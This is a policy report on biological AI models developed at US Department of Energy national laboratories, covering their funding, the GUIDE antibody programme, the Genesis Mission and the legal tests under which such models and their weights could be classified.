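# Classifying biological AI models developed at US national laboratories

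## Biological AI models, national laboratories and government secrecy

The United States government builds AI models for biology at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, often with Department of Defense money. Some of the data used to build these models is public, and some is not. The government can keep its own models from the public in several ways, from not releasing them to classifying them as national security information. Presidents and legislators wrote the secrecy rules with documents and weapon designs in mind, and it is still partly unsettled how those rules apply to a model's weights, the numbers a computer has calculated from DNA data.

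### What the models do

Biologists write DNA in an alphabet of four letters and proteins in an alphabet of twenty, one for each kind of amino acid. A biological foundation model is an AI model trained on very large numbers of these sequences, sometimes with laboratory measurements added, that people can adapt to many tasks. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues use the broader term "biological AI model", which also covers small single-purpose tools and models that work with images or protein structures. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists uses that include designing DNA sequences, finding the genetic basis of a trait and working out the three-dimensional shape of a protein.

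A chemist might use the model to improve a laundry enzyme, a protein of about 300 amino acids that breaks down food stains but falls apart in hot water. The chemist enters the enzyme's sequence with one position blanked out, and the model gives a probability for each of the twenty amino acids that could fill it. If the current amino acid gets 0.02 and another gets 0.40, the model rates the second as twenty times as likely, so the swap may be worth testing. Repeating this along the whole protein ranks all 5,700 possible single changes (300 positions, 19 alternatives each), and the chemist can make the top twenty and test them on stained fabric. Other models produce a predicted shape or a whole new sequence. All these outputs are predictions until someone makes the molecule and tests it, and the Congressional Research Service makes the same point about claims of danger.

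The model learns these probabilities in training. The developer's software blanks out letters in millions of known sequences, has the model fill the gaps, and scores each answer by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better: a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. After each batch, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in a way that would have lowered the score. A large model has billions of weights.

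Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify the model. Seven billion weights at two bytes each make a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. The training sequences influence the values of the weights, although the file does not list the sequences themselves, so the legal status of the data may matter to the status of the model.

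Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The laundry chemist might need it because the original probabilities reflect what is usual in natural proteins and are only a weak guide to behaviour in hot water. With heat measurements on 500 variants of the enzyme, the chemist can fine-tune the model to predict how well variants tolerate heat. This takes far less computing than the original training. Fine-tuning also lets a laboratory start from a public model, add data that it is not allowed to share, and produce new weights whose status is open to argument.

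### Seventeen laboratories, mostly run by contractors

The Department of Energy has long supported biological research. The department descends from the wartime atomic bomb project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed its predecessor to support research on biological and medical uses of radioactive materials as well as on reactors and weapons. It later supported the Human Genome Project. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the department's Biological and Environmental Research programme received $854 million for 2026; the White House requested $396 million for 2027, while a House bill would provide $800 million. The programme also funds the Joint Genome Institute, which sequences plants and microbes and is reorganising its data for analysis by AI. The department's laboratories at Livermore, Oak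 Ridge and Argonne had the world's three fastest supercomputers in the November 2025 ranking.

The government owns all 17 laboratories but runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (Anderson, *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*). Contractors operate the other 16, an arrangement that goes back to the Second World War. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, so the laboratories can compete for scientists (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The contractors include the University of California, which runs the Berkeley laboratory; a Honeywell subsidiary, which runs Sandia; and Battelle, a research organisation that has run the Pacific Northwest laboratory under the same contract since 1964.

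The person who trains a model at Livermore is usually an employee of a private company, working on a government site with government equipment. The company must follow the department's orders, including those on security, because the department writes them into the operating contract. At the eight sites of the nuclear weapons complex, federal staff oversee about 59,000 contractor employees, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress. The laboratories get unusual access in return for this close relationship. Gallo notes that they may see more sensitive government data and more of suppliers' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor can, but may not use this advantage to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

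Ten of the laboratories belong to the department's Office of Science, which mainly funds research meant for publication. Three (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The remaining four work mainly on energy technology, reactors and the clean-up of old nuclear sites. The weapons laboratories also work on biodefense. This is part of a second role, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, in which they apply their science and engineering to other national problems.

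Not all work at the ten science laboratories is open. The table shows the costs of seven laboratories in fiscal year 2025, in millions of dollars, from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The last column includes sources that the table does not list separately.

| Laboratory | Operator | NNSA | Office of Science | Department of Defense | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
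| Livermore | Consortium including Bechtel and the University of California | 2,333 | 86 | 331 | 2,986 |
| Los Alamos | Consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California | 3,551 | 127 | 104 | 4,101 |
| Sandia | Honeywell subsidiary | 3,045 | 85 | 1,293 | 4,843 |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle | 446 | 286 | 89 | 1,583 |
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | 311 | 1,057 | 93 | 2,127 |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | 104 | 716 | 32 | 1,206 |
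| Berkeley | University of California | 25 | 846 | 24 | 1,208 |

Pacific Northwest and Berkeley are both Office of Science laboratories, but Pacific Northwest did more work for the nuclear security agency than for the Office of Science, while Berkeley did almost none for the agency. Which office oversees a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model there began in an open or a sensitive project.

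### How defense agencies pay for the work

The Department of Energy's laboratories and weapons sites did about $2.4 billion of defense work in 2025, more than half of it at Sandia. That total covers every field, and the department does not separate out biology.

The usual route is a "strategic partnership project", in which another agency pays a laboratory for work that the energy budget does not directly fund. The Department of Energy's order *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (August 2026) sets out the steps. The paying agency first confirms in writing that it has legal authority for the deal and that, as far as it knows, the work will not put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies. An Energy Department contracting officer then certifies that the work fits the laboratory's mission and will not harm the department's own programmes, compete with the private sector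 or burden the department later. The contractor may not make this certification. The officer then adds the work and the money to the laboratory's existing contract, and the paying agency covers the full cost.

For routine work, the officer can approve a broad "master scope of work" in advance, and the laboratory itself then decides whether a new project falls inside it. Classified projects, and others that need classification guidance, can use this arrangement only if the responsible federal security official specifically approves. Projects for intelligence agencies need the agreement of the department's intelligence office.

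The order also requires the officials in charge of each site to ensure that information resulting from a partnership project is protected according to the Department of Energy's policies on classified and controlled unclassified information and any security plan specific to the project. The question of secrecy can thus arise when the sponsor and the laboratory agree on the work, or later, when the laboratory has finished a model.

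Defense funding does not by itself make the work secret. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) says that GUIDE, its platform for designing antibodies with AI, began with a request from the Pentagon office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. The U.S. Army's *JPEO-CBRND research featured in Nature, world's leading multidisciplinary science journal* reports that the researchers still published in the journal *Nature* how they had restored antibodies that viral evolution had made ineffective.

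### Public, controlled and classified

Government information falls into roughly three levels of handling. Anyone can access public information, which includes any model whose weights a laboratory has posted for download.

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Staff can work with it without a security clearance but cannot freely post it online, so unclassified information is not always public.

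Classified information is national security information that officials have marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under Executive Order 13526. People need a clearance and a work-related reason to see it, and they must use approved computers and rooms. An official with delegated authority makes the first decision to classify a piece of information. That official must apply the order's legal tests but does not need approval from Congress or a judge.

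The phrase "restricted data" has two meanings that can cause confusion, especially at these laboratories. In everyday speech, it means any data with limits on who may see it, such as patients' genomes that a hospital shares under a privacy agreement. In American law, Restricted Data with capital letters means nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret without any official having to classify it. If a Los Alamos physicist works out a new detail of warhead design, that detail is immediately Restricted Data. The patients' genomes are not Restricted Data, however sensitive they are, and neither is a model trained on them. A safer term for the everyday meaning is "access-controlled data", which covers any data not open to the public, whatever the legal reason.

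### Two similar models under different rules

The main argument for secrecy is that a capable model could help someone make a pathogen. Pannu and colleagues give the most weight to abilities that could make it easier to create pathogens that can spread from person to person and start a pandemic. The arguments against secrecy are that vaccine and diagnostic developers want many of the same abilities, and that outside scientists cannot check or improve a model they are not allowed to use.

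Suppose Livermore and a small company each train a model, and the two models are equally good at the same worrying task. The government owns the Livermore site and sets the security terms of the contract. If Livermore's model meets the legal tests, an authorised official can classify it through an internal government decision, and the laboratory must then restrict access to it. The company's model is private property, perhaps built entirely from public data, and the same official cannot make it secret merely by deciding that it is dangerous.

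Other rules may apply to the company, but they are patchy. Export controls, for instance, require a licence to send certain technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals. The Congressional Research Service finds no federal law that gives any agency broad authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere. The White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless an entity such as a country of concern takes part. A November 2026 policy requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen their orders. This affects what people can do with a model's designs but places no general duty on the model's developer.

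A company can limit access to its models voluntarily. R&D World reported that OpenAI lets vetted developers and selected government partners use GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. Under this arrangement, known as managed access, approved users can run the model under certain conditions, but it is not released to the public. OpenAI chose those conditions and can loosen them. A Livermore employee who wanted to loosen restrictions on a classified model would first need the government to declassify it.

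## What the laboratories and defense agencies are building

The Energy Department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has to handle both models anyone may download and data only cleared staff may see. The Department of Defense pays for AI that designs antibodies, much of it at Livermore. The three weapons laboratories have begun training a language model together on data they cannot easily share with one another.

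### The Genesis Mission and its security clauses

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Under the order, the secretary of energy must set up the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. The platform is to include foundation models for each scientific field it covers, and biotechnology is one of six priority fields the order lists.

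Section 3(a)(v) requires secure access to companies' proprietary data, government-curated datasets, open scientific data, and synthetic data generated by the department's computers. That access must respect "applicable classification, privacy, and intellectual property protections". Section 3(b) requires the secretary to run the whole platform to security standards that fit its national security and competitiveness mission, including applicable classification standards.

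Section 5(c) covers outside partners such as universities and companies. Clause (iii) requires "uniform and stringent" data-access and cybersecurity rules for non-federal collaborators who use the platform's datasets, models or computers. The rules must make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements. Because the clause lists models separately from datasets, a university partner could face conditions on using a model even if all of the model's training data were public. Clause (iv) requires procedures for vetting and authorising users.

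The order extends existing classification rules to the platform where they are "applicable", but it does not classify any dataset or model, and it contains no test for deciding when a model should be closed because of its training data. If a laboratory fine-tuned an open model of microbial genomes on a brewing company's private fermentation records, Section 3(a)(v) would protect the records, but the new weights would fall under model-sharing agreements and ownership policies that the order leaves the secretary to write.

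In their legal commentary *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) list other open questions: who may use the platform, how the department will vet users, and whether the platform will serve science broadly or only national security priorities. They also note that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. Congress had separately given the department $150 million, available through September 2026, for work on "transformational artificial intelligence models".

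### Foundation models for microbes

OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, is the Genesis project that most clearly fits the definition of a biological foundation model. It joins the Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest laboratories with industry partners. According to Berkeley Lab, the team is starting work on models that could eventually direct AI agents running experiments on their own. Berkeley is responsible for models that link a microbe's genes to their functions. The intended uses are industrial and agricultural, such as making fuels and chemicals or recovering critical minerals.

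The team's main obstacle is that datasets on genomes, proteins and metabolism are few compared with the text that language models learn from, and different laboratories organise them differently. OPAL's solution is to have robots produce new data in a standard form. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* (2026) describes one such facility, which studies microbes that live without oxygen. Its researchers also want to translate between instruments, so that a scientist could ask a question using mass spectrometer readings, which identify molecules by their mass, and get genes as the answer.

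OPAL will train its models on these new measurements and on existing data from decades of national laboratory and industry research. The department's Office of Science funds OPAL through its Biological and Environmental Research programme and its Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme. Berkeley Lab's announcement contains no plan for releasing the weights. The industry data could complicate a release if companies supplied any of it on condition that it stay confidential.

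OPAL's modelling work is part of the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which is to build "self-improving" models from the Department of Energy's data and facilities. The department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, lists biology as one of ModCon's areas, alongside materials, chemistry, physics and others. It also describes a shared repository for all Genesis models, with a written record of each model and its data. The department calls the repository secure and searchable, and intends it to serve its own programmes and those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. Staff at all 17 laboratories could therefore easily find models that are closed to everyone else.

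### Genesis-Science-1 and the open models

In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) committed to releasing some Genesis models when it announced the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme to produce open-weight models for science. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company that specialises in open-weight models. The model is meant to help biology, fusion, materials and several other fields.

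For Genesis-Science-1, the U.S. Department of Energy first asked contributors for scientific text, code, documentation and structured technical collections, and then for worked examples by experts, research software and tests. These are mostly materials for building a language model that can answer questions and carry out research tasks, so Genesis-Science-1 may not work like a protein model. The department also invites teams to fine-tune it for particular fields, which could lead to a biological version.

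Universities, companies, nonprofits and the national laboratories can offer data. Applicants first send only a description of the data and state how others may handle it. Each application goes through five reviews: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. In the first round, applications to supply basic training data closed on 14 August, a week after the launch, and the chosen contributors had to deliver by 28 August. The department expects further rounds every three months.

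Judging by their titles, none of the five reviews checks whether the finished model could help someone do harm. The rights-and-handling review is the most likely to catch access-controlled data, and it comes at the right time, before the Department of Energy releases any weights. The department runs the programme with Arcee as its first industry partner. The launch announcements give no budget.

### GUIDE, the Pentagon's antibody programme

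GUIDE stands for Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering. The Department of Defense's Chemical and Biological Defense Program funds it, and Livermore leads the computational work, with Los Alamos, Sandia, universities and companies as partners. According to Burkhalter (2024), in *GUIDE Program Prepares DOD to Defend Against the Unknown*, the program aims to take a drug candidate through evaluation, up to the first human trials, in 100 days or less. Burkhalter writes that developing a drug usually takes ten years and costs about $1.5 billion.

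The programme's best-known result came from an attempt to repair an antibody by computer, described in *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron* (Desautels, Arrildt and colleagues, 2024). Antibodies are proteins that stick to a virus and block it. The one in the study, COV2-2130, is the molecule from which one of the two antibodies in the drug Evusheld descends. Evusheld protected people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, but it lost much of its strength when the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus appeared in late 2021. COV2-2130 became about 1,000 times weaker against the Omicron strain BA.1.1.

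The inputs were the antibody's amino acid sequence, the part of the virus it binds, and three-dimensional structures of the two bound together. Nobody had yet published an experimental structure of that part of Omicron, so the team started with an estimated one. The software could change the amino acid at up to nine of 25 positions in the antibody, which allows more than 10^17 possible sequences.

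The software judged each candidate antibody on five properties: how tightly it would bind to Omicron BA.1, to BA.1.1 and to the older Delta variant, how stable it would be in heat, and how closely it resembled natural human antibodies. The team included resemblance because a drug has to work inside a human body. Simulations and related structural calculations were used to estimate binding and stability, and a small language model trained on a large database of human antibody sequences scored the resemblance.

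Even a supercomputer could not simulate every sequence, so the team used Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to pick the candidates most worth testing next. In less than three weeks the software evaluated more than 125,000 antibodies. The team kept the 3,809 in the "Pareto optimal set", meaning that no other antibody was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. From these they chose 376 varied designs to make and test.

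Most of the designs failed, but the team needed only one good one. The laboratories tested the designs in two overlapping batches. In the larger batch, only about 6% bound the Omicron strain BA.1 better than the original antibody did, and 5% bound BA.1.1 better. The best design had four changed amino acids, and about 8 nanograms per millilitre of it halved infection by either BA.1 or BA.1.1 in cell cultures. It was at least 50 times as potent as the original against the later strains BA.4 and BA.5. In mice given a dose the day before infection, it cut the amount of BA.1.1 genetic material in the lungs about 53,000-fold compared with an unrelated antibody. The original antibody no longer protected mice against that strain.

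The redesigned antibody later failed against BQ.1.1 and XBB, Omicron descendants with further mutations in the region it binds.

*Preemptive optimization of a clinical antibody for broad neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Zhu, Rajan and colleagues, 2025) describes the GUIDE team's work with AstraZeneca on a newer antibody. The team tested how each single amino acid change in the virus's binding region affected the antibody's ability to attach. They then redesigned the antibody against 44 targets: 24 past and current versions of the virus and 20 that might appear later. This time they used two rounds of design, using laboratory results from the first to guide the second.

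One of the mutations they had prepared for later spread. Against a strain that carried it, the amount of antibody needed for half the maximum effect fell from 977 to 11 nanograms per millilitre. But the new antibody was almost useless against JN.1.16 and KP.3, whose lineage had gained a dozen or more mutations in one jump. The method can prepare an antibody for small steps in a virus's evolution but is much less reliable for large ones.

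### The measurements behind the antibody models

The 2024 design needed no earlier measurements of how well similar antibodies bound. GUIDE has since invested heavily in such measurements. A-Alpha Bio, a Seattle company, has a method that can test millions of antibody–virus pairs at once. According to the company's announcement (insideHPC, 2023), it and Livermore had already measured tens of millions of interactions between antibodies and coronavirus variants. A further $2.4 million subcontract extended the work to five families of pathogens that the Department of Defense considers priorities, which are not named in the announcement.

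Livermore and others supply a library of antibodies, and A-Alpha tests each one against many variants of a pathogen's proteins. Livermore trains models on the results, the models propose new antibodies, and A-Alpha tests those, repeating the cycle.

This data is probably more sensitive than a finished antibody. When a mutated viral protein no longer sticks to an antibody, a drug designer learns which weakness to fix, but the same result could in principle help someone who wanted a virus to evade treatment. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless published their scan of the mutations that defeat AstraZeneca's antibody.

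Good measurements are also scarce. In a 2026 survey, *Machine Learning Models Assisting the Development of Antibody Therapeutics and Vaccines*, Livermore researchers Leno da Silva, Landajuela and colleagues know of no model that users can fully trust to predict binding between antibodies and their targets in general. They blame much of this on the data. Public datasets contain far more about the COVID-19 virus than about other targets, and results from a single laboratory can have quirks that cause a model to make errors elsewhere. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Innovating antibody design driven by artificial intelligence* describes a "data factory" to fill the gap, with funding from ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. If data is the main constraint, withholding the measurements may slow a competitor more than withholding the software would.

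Parts of GUIDE are public. The team deposited sequence data from the 2024 paper in GenBank, a public database. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Repo* (2024) announced a code archive in March of that year. The archive has an open licence, but it is a reference copy to support the paper, and nobody can run the GUIDE platform from it. GUIDE is a chain of simulations, search software and smaller models, so there is no single file of weights to release or withhold. Officials who wanted to restrict it would have to decide separately about the measurements, trained models, code and designs.

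### What is public about classified AI

The National Nuclear Security Administration openly wants to train AI on classified data. In December 2025, Sandia Lab News announced that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore had together built a prototype language model called Chandler. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the agency's simulation programme, said in the article that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets".

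Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos used federated learning, a way to train one model on data held in several places. According to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025), each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets of weights, and each laboratory starts the next round of training from that average.

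The aim of the work described in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) is to share the model without sharing the data. The work starts from Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, in sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It is a working example of a public model learning from data that its builders cannot publish.

The laboratories do not assume the weights are safe to share. Their computing executives signed a memorandum of understanding before the sites exchanged any, and researchers are still working on how to keep the model from memorising and repeating its training data. The nuclear agency's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme pays for the project. Neither insideHPC's account nor Carlson's slides mentions a public release. It is unclear from insideHPC's account whether the prototype was trained on classified data or only on other material that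 the laboratories cannot easily share.

Chandler does not appear to be a biological project. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* lists Chandler's purpose as "ND", or nuclear deterrence. The laboratories hope AI can shorten modernisation work in that field, which now takes more than a decade. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), the agency's first demonstration of the Genesis platform was also non-biological. It was Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed and built with the help of AI and 3D printing.

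Biology appears in two places in the public record of the weapons laboratories' AI work. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models. The agency listed "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among the machine's future uses, along with research on ageing plutonium. Sandia National Laboratories reports that a joint team with Livermore tested a language model for biosafety risks in a pilot with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. In both cases the laboratories were using or testing general language models, and neither account describes a new model trained on biological data.

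A web search found no publicly acknowledged classified biological foundation model. This is weak evidence that no classified model of this kind exists, because a single search can miss a line in a budget document or technical report, and an agency can keep a project's existence secret as well as its contents.

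## When a biological model can be classified

An official who wanted to classify a biological model would normally do so under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which still applies. Under the order, the first decision to make something secret is called "original classification". The order does not mention AI, but its definition of information includes documentary material "regardless of its physical form or characteristics", which covers a file of model weights.

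The official can classify the weights only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority.
2. The government owns or controls the weights, produced them, or had someone produce them on its behalf.
3. The weights concern at least one of the eight subjects in section 1.4 of the order.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

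### Who decides, and about which models

The president, the vice-president and agency heads have original classification authority, as do officials whom the president designates. They can delegate it in writing to other government officials, but only as far as the work requires. Everyone with this authority must take yearly training, which covers how to avoid classifying too much.

In 2022, the energy department and its nuclear security agency had ten officials between them who could make original classification decisions. According to the Department of Energy (2022), one of them, the director of its Office of Classification, made almost all of those decisions. The Pentagon has hundreds of such officials, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. When the Pentagon pays for a model at Livermore, officials in either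 department might have a claim to decide whether it is classified.

The scientists who build a model cannot decide whether to classify it, because they work for a contractor and only government officials can hold classification authority. A Livermore researcher who believes a new model needs classifying must protect it as the order requires and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide.

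Government control is easy to show for a laboratory's own model. The contractor trains the weights for the government, so even a model trained entirely on public DNA sequences meets this condition. If a laboratory such as Livermore fine-tunes a university's open-weight protein model, an official can consider classifying the new weights, but the university's original stays public, and anyone with similar data could repeat the fine-tuning.

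### Which subjects could cover biology

The broadest relevant entry in section 1.4 is (e), "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Every biological model is a scientific matter, so whether (e) covers a model depends on whether it relates to national security, which the order defines as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. A model that predicts how a virus could escape the antibody drug issued to soldiers relates directly to defense. An official would need a long chain of argument to link a model that predicts wheat yields to defense.

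Entry (h) covers "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction", a term that includes biological weapons under the statutory definition the order borrows. It is less clear when a model "pertains to" developing one. The entry could be read narrowly, to cover information about actual weapons and weapons programmes, or broadly, to cover anything a weapon-maker might find useful, including much of ordinary microbiology. The narrow reading seems more natural because the order elsewhere protects basic research, but a model built specifically to predict what makes a virus spread more easily could fall under (h) on either reading. No known public decision applies the entry to a set of weights.

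Two other entries could apply in some cases. Entry (c) covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and (g) covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, projects and plans related to national security. A model that exposed a gap in the military's defenses against disease might come under (g) even if it didn't help anyone make a weapon.

### Describing the damage

An official can mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official does not have to prepare a written description of the damage at the time. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which implements the order, requires the official to be able to support the decision in writing if someone later challenges it.

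A good description of the damage from releasing a model would name a capability and compare it with what is already available. "AI could help terrorists" would be too general, because it applies equally to a search engine. An official could instead write that the model identifies mutations that defeat the antibody in the military stockpile and that the best public model does not. The official would need test results to make that comparison. If a public model did just as well, it would be hard to explain what further damage releasing the government's model could do.

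The order does not require the official to weigh this damage against the model's potential benefits, such as speeding up vaccine development. Officials may consider those benefits, because the order permits classification but never requires it. The order explicitly provides for weighing the public interest only at declassification, and then only in "exceptional cases". This is a weakness in the test for biology, where the same model is often useful for both attack and treatment.

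### Limits on the power to classify

When there is significant doubt about whether something needs to be classified, the official must leave it unclassified, and when the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. Read literally, this rule should keep many biological models unclassified, because specialists often disagree about how much a model's predictions would help someone who still had to do the laboratory work. But under the order, the rule creates no rights that a court can enforce, so it depends heavily on the official's own caution.

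Section 1.7 also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. For instance, a laboratory could not ask for classification to hide that its expensive model had done worse than a start-up's.

The same section protects "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security" from classification. This is the most important limit for biological models, but the order does not define basic research, and the protection does not apply when the link to national security is clear. A general model of how microbes' genes work would probably be protected. If the laboratory then fine-tuned it to predict which drugs would fail against a likely biological weapon, the new version would be closer to applied defense work and would probably not be protected.

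The official must also set a date or event that ends the classification, and should first look for one less than ten years away. If there isn't one, the usual period is ten years and the normal maximum is 25. Information that would clearly reveal "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for up to 75 years.

An event may work better than a date as the trigger for declassifying an AI model. An official could set the model to be declassified when an open-weight model matches it on a named test. Ten years is a long time in AI, and biological information can go out of date too. For example, the antibody that Livermore's GUIDE team redesigned against Omicron stopped working against later strains.

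Classifying a model after a laboratory has posted it is close to useless. The government can reclassify information it has declassified and released only if an agency head approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. If the information is on the internet, the agency must consider how often people have viewed and copied it. Section 1.7 has no separate procedure for a model that was never classified, but the agency would face the same problem of recovering the copies.

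### Challenging a decision

Anyone with authorised access to the weights can challenge their classification, and the order encourages this. The challenge must be in writing but can be as simple as asking why the model is classified. The agency should answer within 60 days. If it has not answered within 120, the challenger can take the challenge to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can overrule the agency. The weights stay classified in the meantime, and the agency may not punish the challenger.

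This procedure doesn't help a university biologist who has never had access to the model. Outsiders can ask the agency to review whether information still needs to be classified, and appeal to the same panel if the agency refuses. They can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency withhold classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. A judge can check whether they are, although courts usually defer to agencies on national security.

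There is good reason to doubt that officials keep to these limits. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that administrations of both parties have exploited overclassification. The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and prevent other parts of the department from using vital data. The Air Force notice reported by ExecutiveGov also mentions high error rates and frequent overclassification. Neither Feinberg's statement nor the notice is about biology, but the same officials would apply the same rules to it.

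### Nuclear information starts out secret

Congress made an exception for nuclear information. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a booklet for staff, explains that people saw nuclear weapons as uniquely destructive, so they believed slowing their spread would take extraordinary measures. The Atomic Energy Act therefore defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy.

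The definition covers "all data", no matter who produced it, and people often call such information "born secret". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), staff must presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of the Office of Classification decides. If a private person produced it without a government contract, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must make the decision personally and in writing, and the department must publish a notice of the decision. The executive order contains no such power over private work.

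| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Subjects | Eight, some very broad | Three, all nuclear |
| Starting point | Unclassified until an official decides | Secret until an official decides otherwise |
| Purely private information | Outside the order | Secretary or deputy secretary can classify it |
| Usual time limit | 10 to 25 years | None |
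| Last appeal within government | Interagency panel | Department of Energy |

Nuclear secrets can still be declassified, although their classification has no time limit. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, requires continuous review to find data that the government can publish without undue risk. Before classifying new information, the director must also consider whether publishing it would benefit public welfare, education and economic growth. In this one respect, the nuclear rules are more open than the executive order.

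Congress has passed no equivalent law for biology, probably in part for practical reasons. The first nuclear weapons needed rare materials and enormous factories, which a government could control. Pathogens occur in nature, and hospitals, farms and vaccine companies all have to study them. A law that made all data on dangerous microbes secret from the start would apply to a patient's test results.

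A laboratory's nuclear work does not affect whether its biological models are Restricted Data, because the act defines Restricted Data by subject, not by which laboratory produced it. The department's regulations generally presume that basic sciences, including biology, are unclassified. That presumption applies only to nuclear classification, so it does not stop an official from classifying a model under the executive order.

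In rare cases, a biological model could contain Restricted Data. Suppose a laboratory used a protein model to design molecules that collect uranium from mine water. The Department of Energy lists uranium ore among the subjects it presumes to be unclassified, so this work would normally be open. But if the model revealed a critical step in making material for nuclear weapons, its weights could contain Restricted Data, even though the step involved a protein.

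The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would make the regulations expire after five years unless the secretary extends them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 if it drew no significant objections. The Atomic Energy Act would stay in force even if the regulations expired.

### What the classification guides cover

Most laboratory staff never see an original classification decision. They look up earlier decisions in a classification guide, a document that lists which facts about a subject are classified. Each guide must precisely identify the information to protect and give its level, the reason for classifying it, and the date or event for declassification. A guide for antibody models might list the name of the virus as unclassified and the mutations that defeat a stockpiled drug as Secret. Trained staff then mark new documents according to the guide, which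 is a form of derivative classification.

Agencies must review their classification guides at least every five years. In its 2022 review, the Department of Energy checked all 128 of its guides and found that 88 of them contained a total of 3,374 topics classified under the executive order. The reviewers recommended longer classification for 12 topics and shorter classification for none, and concluded that the department needed no new guides.

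The review does not list the guides' titles or mention AI or biology. Almost all its examples of specialist training for classifiers are nuclear, such as weapon design, weapon testing and several methods of separating isotopes. Because these are only examples, and the department limits who may see the guides, the review does not show whether a biological guide exists.

Other documents show that the department has had at least some guidance on biological defense. A Department of Energy (2021) contact list names the person to call about classification guidance for chemical and biological defense. The redacted version of a 2005 guide to declassifying the department's historical records has a chapter on the same subject. The History News Network notes that the subject was one of 15 categories of department information exempt from automatic declassification.

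The military has its own classification guidance, including the U.S. Army regulation *Classification of Former Chemical Warfare, Chemical and Biological Defense* (2005). The Department of Defense's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Survivability Security Classification Guide (SCG)* (2017) covers how well important military systems would withstand CBRN attacks. Both documents are older than today's biological foundation models, and neither mentions AI in its title or public summary.

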